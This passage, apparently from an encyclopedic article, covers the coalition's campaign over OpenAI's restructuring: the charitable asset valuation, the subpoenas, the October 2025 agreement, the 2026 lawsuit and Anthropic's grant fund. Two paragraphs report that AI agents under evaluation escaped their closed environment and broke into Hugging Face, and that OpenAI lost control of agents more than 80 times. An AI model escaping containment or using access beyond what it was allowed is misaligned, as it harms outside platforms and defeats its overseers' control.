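| $300 billion | March 2025 | The whole business, in a later funding round |

The petition set a more cautious minimum of $97.4 billion, about a third of Blackwell's figure. That number is also questionable because it came from a bid by Musk, who owned a competing AI company, and Altman rejected the bid at once.

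Even an honest valuation would have been difficult. The nonprofit had a small share of early profits but was entitled to everything above the investors' caps. That right would be worth little if OpenAI did only moderately well, and an enormous amount if it became as profitable as its founders thought possible. Its control of the company also had value, but no market price.

### Blackwell's position

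Blackwell described the campaign's aims more mildly than the petition did. "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit," he told KQED. He added, "Nor are we wagging our fingers around the good or bad of AI." He wanted the assets "properly accounted for" and "an independent entity that comes out the other end". According to the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, he also told Politico that the campaign "isn't about trying to stop the conversion".

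Yet his name came first on a petition to halt the restructuring. The two positions are compatible if the halt was to last only until OpenAI had paid a fair price, as in the health-care cases. But the petitioners also argued that giving up nonprofit control was itself a breach of trust, and a high price would not obviously remedy that. The petition also expressed concern about AI itself, criticizing OpenAI for disbanding a long-term safety team and citing warnings from current and former staff about human extinction.

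Fortune contrasted the coalition's focus on fair market value with an open letter to Bonta, backed by former OpenAI employees, that dealt more directly with who would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

### OpenAI changes its plan

OpenAI's first response to the petition was conciliatory, telling KQED that it was not selling the nonprofit but "doubling down on its work", and that it wanted advice from community leaders. On April 15 it named the members of a commission to advise on its philanthropy, including the labor leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of The California Endowment. The endowment's current head had signed the petition. Aguilar called the commission "a calculated distraction from the core problem" in the Associated Press article *OpenAI picks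 labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers*.

On May 5 OpenAI conceded the main point. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would control it and own a large block of its shares. OpenAI said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The coalition can reasonably claim some influence, though it was one of several groups pressing OpenAI, and only the attorneys general could sue on the public's behalf. Jennings still intended to check that the nonprofit would keep "appropriate control", according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025).

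Investors did not seem alarmed. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman thought the new plan was "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise". In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) reported that the finance chief of SoftBank, a major investor, said "nothing has really changed".

Blackwell was glad that OpenAI was responding to questions about its plan, but he thought it had missed the main problem, "the independence from profit-seeking of the OpenAI nonprofit". In a separate statement, he called on OpenAI to move its charitable assets to "an independent public trust completely separate from any for-profit interests". His concern makes sense, because a charity that holds mostly one company's shares has a strong reason to want that company to make money. But a trust with no tie to any for-profit business could not order OpenAI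 to delay a dangerous product, although it could spend heavily on AI safety.

### OpenAI's reply of May 15

Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page reply. They wrote that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the new company's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. Any sale of the company or change to its mission would also need the nonprofit's approval. The lawyers said OpenAI needed ordinary shares because many investors had declined to take part under the old structure, while Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion. They also denied that Microsoft had ever controlled OpenAI and said the board had become stronger since 2023, with more independent directors and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy.

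In their legal section, the lawyers answered three of the petition's claims. They denied that OpenAI had diverted any charitable assets. In 2019, they said, the nonprofit had received a capped stake in the new company, at a fair value based on an independent appraisal, and the right to profits above the caps. It still held both, and they were now its main charitable assets. The lawyers argued that the cases cited in the petition did not apply, because those cases involved fraudulent telemarketers and charities that allegedly gave property to their own members. On tax, they argued that a charity may control a profitable business that also benefits others, as the Mozilla Foundation does with the company behind the Firefox browser. They also considered the remedies pointless, because the nonprofit was not converting or giving up control, so there was nothing to stop and no reason to value its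 assets using Musk's "sham bid". They declined to argue about the extent of Bonta's authority over a Delaware corporation, since they were cooperating with both states.

OpenAI's point about the appraisal is serious if the appraisal was sound, because the petitioners had offered no valuation of their own for the 2019 assets. OpenAI's evidence that it had reported the transfer to the state is weaker, because its lawyers cited a routine annual filing from November 2020, more than a year and a half after the transfer.

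They were also unfair to the petitioners in calling it "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, because that had been the announced plan when the coalition filed its petition. Lovely made this criticism and identified another change that they had played down in their reply. Under the existing company's operating agreement, the duty to the mission took precedence over profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the two, and legal scholars could find no case in which a court had held such a corporation liable for neglecting its public purpose. The nonprofit's power to dismiss directors is a safeguard only if its board is willing to use it, and in 2023 the board had tried to remove Altman and failed.

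The lawyers also wrote that the coalition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". Some of those positions did overlap with Musk's. The January letter had called arguments from his lawsuit persuasive, the petition used his bid as its minimum price, and his lawyer cited the coalition's support, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. But the reply contained no evidence that the coalition was working with Musk. Aguilar was indignant, particularly because OpenAI was emailing the coalition's members at the same time to propose a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals".

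Although the nonprofit would keep control, it would still exchange its right to all profits above the caps for shares in the new company. Whether that was fair depended on how many shares it got. The reply included a promise of "a substantial equity stake" but no percentage.

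## The subpoena, the October 2025 agreement and later dealings with AI companies

In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers told Attorney General Bonta that the coalition's positions echoed those of OpenAI's competitors. Over the next few months OpenAI used its litigation with Elon Musk to look for a connection.

### The subpoena

Musk was suing OpenAI, claiming that it had taken his money and then abandoned its nonprofit mission. Parties to a lawsuit can subpoena outsiders, legally requiring them to provide documents or testimony, and OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. One was the San Francisco Foundation, according to the article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Others were Encode, which works on AI policy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

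In many of the subpoenas, OpenAI asked, among other things, whether Musk funded the nonprofit or was involved with it in any way. Recipients complained that the demands were too broad and looked like intimidation, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received two subpoenas in early August, one for the organization and one for himself.

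Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the critics of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding, The Decoder reported.

Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, told NBC News that the foundation criticized OpenAI because philanthropy is its field. She described OpenAI as "effectively one of the largest nonprofit entities in history", with assets meant to benefit humanity. The coalition and Musk shared some positions, which gave OpenAI some reason to ask about ties between them but does not show that any existed. The foundation can afford lawyers more easily than the small advocacy groups that received similar demands.

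### What California and Delaware required

Bonta and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, let the restructuring go ahead on October 28, 2025. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Bonta's office and OpenAI had signed the day before, set out his conditions. Jennings issued a statement of no objection with similar conditions. OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

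The OpenAI Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares called Class N. As long as it holds them, it keeps broadly the powers over directors, any sale and any change of mission that OpenAI's lawyers had promised in May. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to issue almost any new shares that carry votes for directors. The foundation would keep these rights, including the right to choose the board, even if it sold all its ordinary shares.

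The strictest terms concern safety. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not profit, when they decide questions of safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of an AI model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.

OpenAI also agreed to keep its headquarters in California, report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission, and meet regularly with Bonta's office. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement over this. The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights, or a move out of California. Bonta may hire experts to review such a step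 at the nonprofit's expense. He reserved all his existing rights, so he could still sue, but he did not gain a veto.

Bonta's office relied "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI had told it, including that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. The agreement is therefore a weak independent check on the price. Bonta's promise not to object depends on complete information, so he has reason to reopen the matter if OpenAI left out something important.

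Jennings' office, the Delaware Department of Justice, hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the transaction. One of the office's three stated aims was fair financial treatment of the nonprofit, but neither its announcement nor California's memorandum included a valuation.

### The nonprofit's 26 percent

The missing percentage in OpenAI's May reply turned out to be about 26. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, put the value of the nonprofit's shares at about $130 billion (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*). Microsoft received a stake worth $135 billion, which it described as 27 percent. The value of the whole company follows from Microsoft's figures:

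- $135 billion ÷ 0.27 = $500 billion for the whole company
- $130 billion ÷ $500 billion = 26 percent for the nonprofit

The remaining 47 percent, worth about $235 billion, belonged to employees and other investors. OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune.

Whether 26 percent was a good exchange for the profits above the investors' caps depends on how much OpenAI eventually produces for its owners. As an example, assume an invented total of $1 trillion for the caps, leaving out the small share the nonprofit would have received before investors reached them. If OpenAI produced $800 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old arrangement and $208 billion under the new one. If OpenAI produced $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the old arrangement and $1.3 trillion under the new one. The nonprofit would get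 the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI produced about $1.35 trillion.

The nonprofit gains from the exchange below that figure and loses above it. It will receive more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation, but Taylor did not give that valuation or the number of shares. A practical advantage of the new shares is that the nonprofit can sell some of them and spend the money now.

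### What the coalition asked for and what it got

The coalition made its main demands in the April 2025 petition. By the end of October, it had part of what it wanted on control but little on its other demands.

| Demand | Result by October 28, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Halt the restructuring until the charitable assets are safe | OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control, then completed a revised restructuring |
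| Value all the charitable assets independently | Delaware hired a financial adviser, but neither state's terms included a valuation |
| Put people with no stake in the profits in charge | One director served only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had to add a second within a year |
| Move the assets to charities independent of OpenAI | Refused: the assets stayed with the OpenAI Foundation |

EyesOnOpenAI nevertheless commended Bonta for listening to its concerns and for his commitment to enforcing directors' duties and dealing with conflicts of interest, but said it was still worried about the nonprofit's independence and the valuation. In a statement to Politico that the San Francisco Foundation reproduced, Bell said the coalition had been "clear and consistent" in asking for a fair, independent valuation and independent governance. The San Francisco Examiner reported that the outcome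 had deeply disappointed consumer and community advocates. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that experts and advocates saw many ways for the company to end up in charge despite the nonprofit's formal control.

The coalition had good reason to stay on friendly terms with Bonta, who could still enforce the agreement. It is hard to say how much credit the coalition deserves for the concessions. Jennings' office attributed OpenAI's change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general and did not mention outside groups. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his investigation had lasted a year and a half. That would put its start in the spring of 2024, well before the coalition first wrote to him.

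Blackwell was the foundation's main spokesman on OpenAI in the first months of the campaign, but he seems to have left the subject to colleagues after May 2025. Bell spoke for the foundation that October, and leaders of partner organizations made most of the coalition's public statements in 2026.

### The coalition goes back to Bonta

Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and on May 6 the coalition drew on evidence from the trial in a letter asking Bonta to revisit the October agreement. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition argued that OpenAI's leaders had judged the company's structure by what they personally stood to gain. It also cited text messages between Sam Altman and Microsoft executives as a reason to ask whether Microsoft had picked OpenAI's board.

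The requests were narrower than those of 2025. The coalition wanted an independent valuation, and the transfer of any additional assets owed to the nonprofit, before OpenAI sold shares to the public. It also asked Bonta to check whether the nonprofit's governance guarded against conflicts of interest. Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity said the evidence increasingly suggested that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" from Bonta. If he is right, the agreement's conditions would support reopening it.

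Later in May the jury rejected Musk's suit because he had waited too long to file it, without settling whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict removed a threat to OpenAI's stock offering but left open the questions of charity law the coalition had raised. Musk's delay did not bind the state, and the October memorandum states that it does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

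The week after the verdict, the coalition wrote to Bonta again, this time about OpenAI's contract to buy computing infrastructure from Cerebras Systems, a chip company. According to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its director Adam D'Angelo and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever were all investors in Cerebras. The coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing". It asked Bonta to investigate the contract, obtain the documents and find out whether OpenAI had kept details from his office.

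The investments create a conflict of interest, because a large order from OpenAI can make Cerebras shares more valuable. Whether that conflict amounts to a breach depends on whether the people with shares disclosed them, and whether directors without shares approved the contract on fair terms. The coalition relied partly on a California statute about charities' dealings with their own directors. That statute may be a poor fit if the buyer was OpenAI's for-profit company. Another difficulty is that the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation.

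Montana's attorney general and nine colleagues had similar worries. On May 12, they asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock offerings, to examine OpenAI's filings carefully. According to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026), they feared that Altman's reported business interests could endanger state pension funds, which might have to buy OpenAI shares through index-style funds.

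### The appeal to the SEC

In July the coalition also went to the SEC. Aguilar and Bracy argued that the regulator should pause the offering, or set conditions on it, until OpenAI had disclosed all the risks of being controlled by a charity. They warned that the nonprofit's directors must put its mission ahead of the share price, and that a court might one day order the company to give the nonprofit more shares at other shareholders' expense.

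The coalition was now addressing investors, and its argument had changed somewhat. It had told Bonta that the nonprofit was too weak to restrain the company, but it told investors that the nonprofit had almost complete control over who ran the company. Both can be true, because the nonprofit has strong legal powers but may never use them. In that case, investors would face little risk from the structure until a new board or a court took the mission seriously.

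Aguilar and Bracy also wrote that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. That claim is too simple, because Delaware used Moelis, but the public still has no published appraisal to check the price against. Aguilar and Bracy reported that Bonta's office, responding to a public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, but did not say what it covered.

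### Compliance and the state's lawsuit

The most detailed account of OpenAI's compliance with the agreement comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. OpenAI had subpoenaed both groups, so they are not neutral, but their report credits OpenAI where it complied. The nonprofit still had its Class N shares, and Kolter testified at Musk's trial that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and that nobody had resisted.

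Other commitments were unfulfilled or in doubt in September 2026. Ten months after the restructuring, OpenAI had not named the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer. The nonprofit had no chief executive, and there was no public sign of any staff devoted to overseeing the company. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Formally, the nonprofit's committee has the final say over that work.

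A serious security failure had already tested the arrangement in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was evaluating had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September, served OpenAI with a subpoena of his own, which the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

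On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about their safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and answered the state's subpoenas with little beyond what was already public. In the October agreement, OpenAI had promised Bonta's office timely information about its operations.

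OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

The suit concerns security and consumer protection. It doesn't challenge the value of the nonprofit's stake or ask for a separate charity, and the coalition had not obtained either by early December. But it does make the nonprofit answerable in court for the company's actions. If the state wins penalties from the OpenAI Foundation itself, the money could come from the charitable assets that the coalition wanted to protect.

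### Early grants and the delayed stock offering

The OpenAI Foundation said at the restructuring that it would spend $25 billion on health research and on "AI resilience", meaning ways to reduce the risks of AI. It gave no timetable. Its first large round of grants came from a smaller program, the $50 million People-First AI Fund. In December 2025 the fund gave $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organizations across the United States, an average of about $195,000 each. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reported another $9.5 million in grants, which brought the total to $50 million, and a commitment of a further $50 million for 2026.

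These amounts are useful to a community group but tiny for the donor. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain put the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion by September, so the planned spending is about half of 1 percent of that. Private foundations must generally pay out 5 percent a year, which would be about $10 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is not legally a private foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in January 2026 that this exemption, along with the shared board members and the subpoenas, had unsettled other nonprofit leaders. Many community organizations now have to think of OpenAI as a possible funder as well as a company to regulate.

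A stock offering would give the nonprofit's stake a public price and make its shares easier to sell. It would also make the coalition's main request harder to grant, because giving the nonprofit more shares would then reduce the holdings of ordinary investors and pension funds. The October agreement requires notice to Bonta of changes such as a loss of nonprofit control, but not of an offering itself.

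In September 2026 OpenAI ruled out going public that year, and Altman told Fortune that it would not rush (Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By December 1 it expected to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had lowered both targets because investors showed less interest than it had hoped. At that valuation a 26 percent stake would be worth $325 billion, although each sale of new shares reduces the nonprofit's percentage unless the nonprofit also receives more shares.

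### Anthropic's fund at the San Francisco Foundation

On November 10, 2026, six days before Bonta's lawsuit, the San Francisco Foundation announced a $50 million commitment from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot and competes directly with OpenAI.

The money goes into a donor advised fund, so the foundation has the final say on each grant. The San Francisco Foundation (2026) says the fund will support community organizations across the Bay Area, with a focus on San Francisco, and will make all its grants by the end of 2027. This deadline addresses the common complaint that money sits idle in donor advised funds.

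The first four grants total $500,000, or 1 percent of the commitment. The recipients, none of which works on AI policy, are the SF-Marin Food Bank; GLIDE, which serves free meals in the Tenderloin, a poor downtown district; the Interfaith Winter Shelter; and a toy program that San Francisco firefighters have run since 1949.

The commitment is large for the foundation, which took in $227 million in contributions in the year to June 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It is about as much as staff and trustees granted that year through the foundation's own programs. "Anthropic is making a real commitment to the place it calls home," Blackwell said in the announcement, adding that he hoped others would follow. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said the company had chosen the foundation for its deep knowledge of the Bay Area. Neither mentioned OpenAI in those statements.
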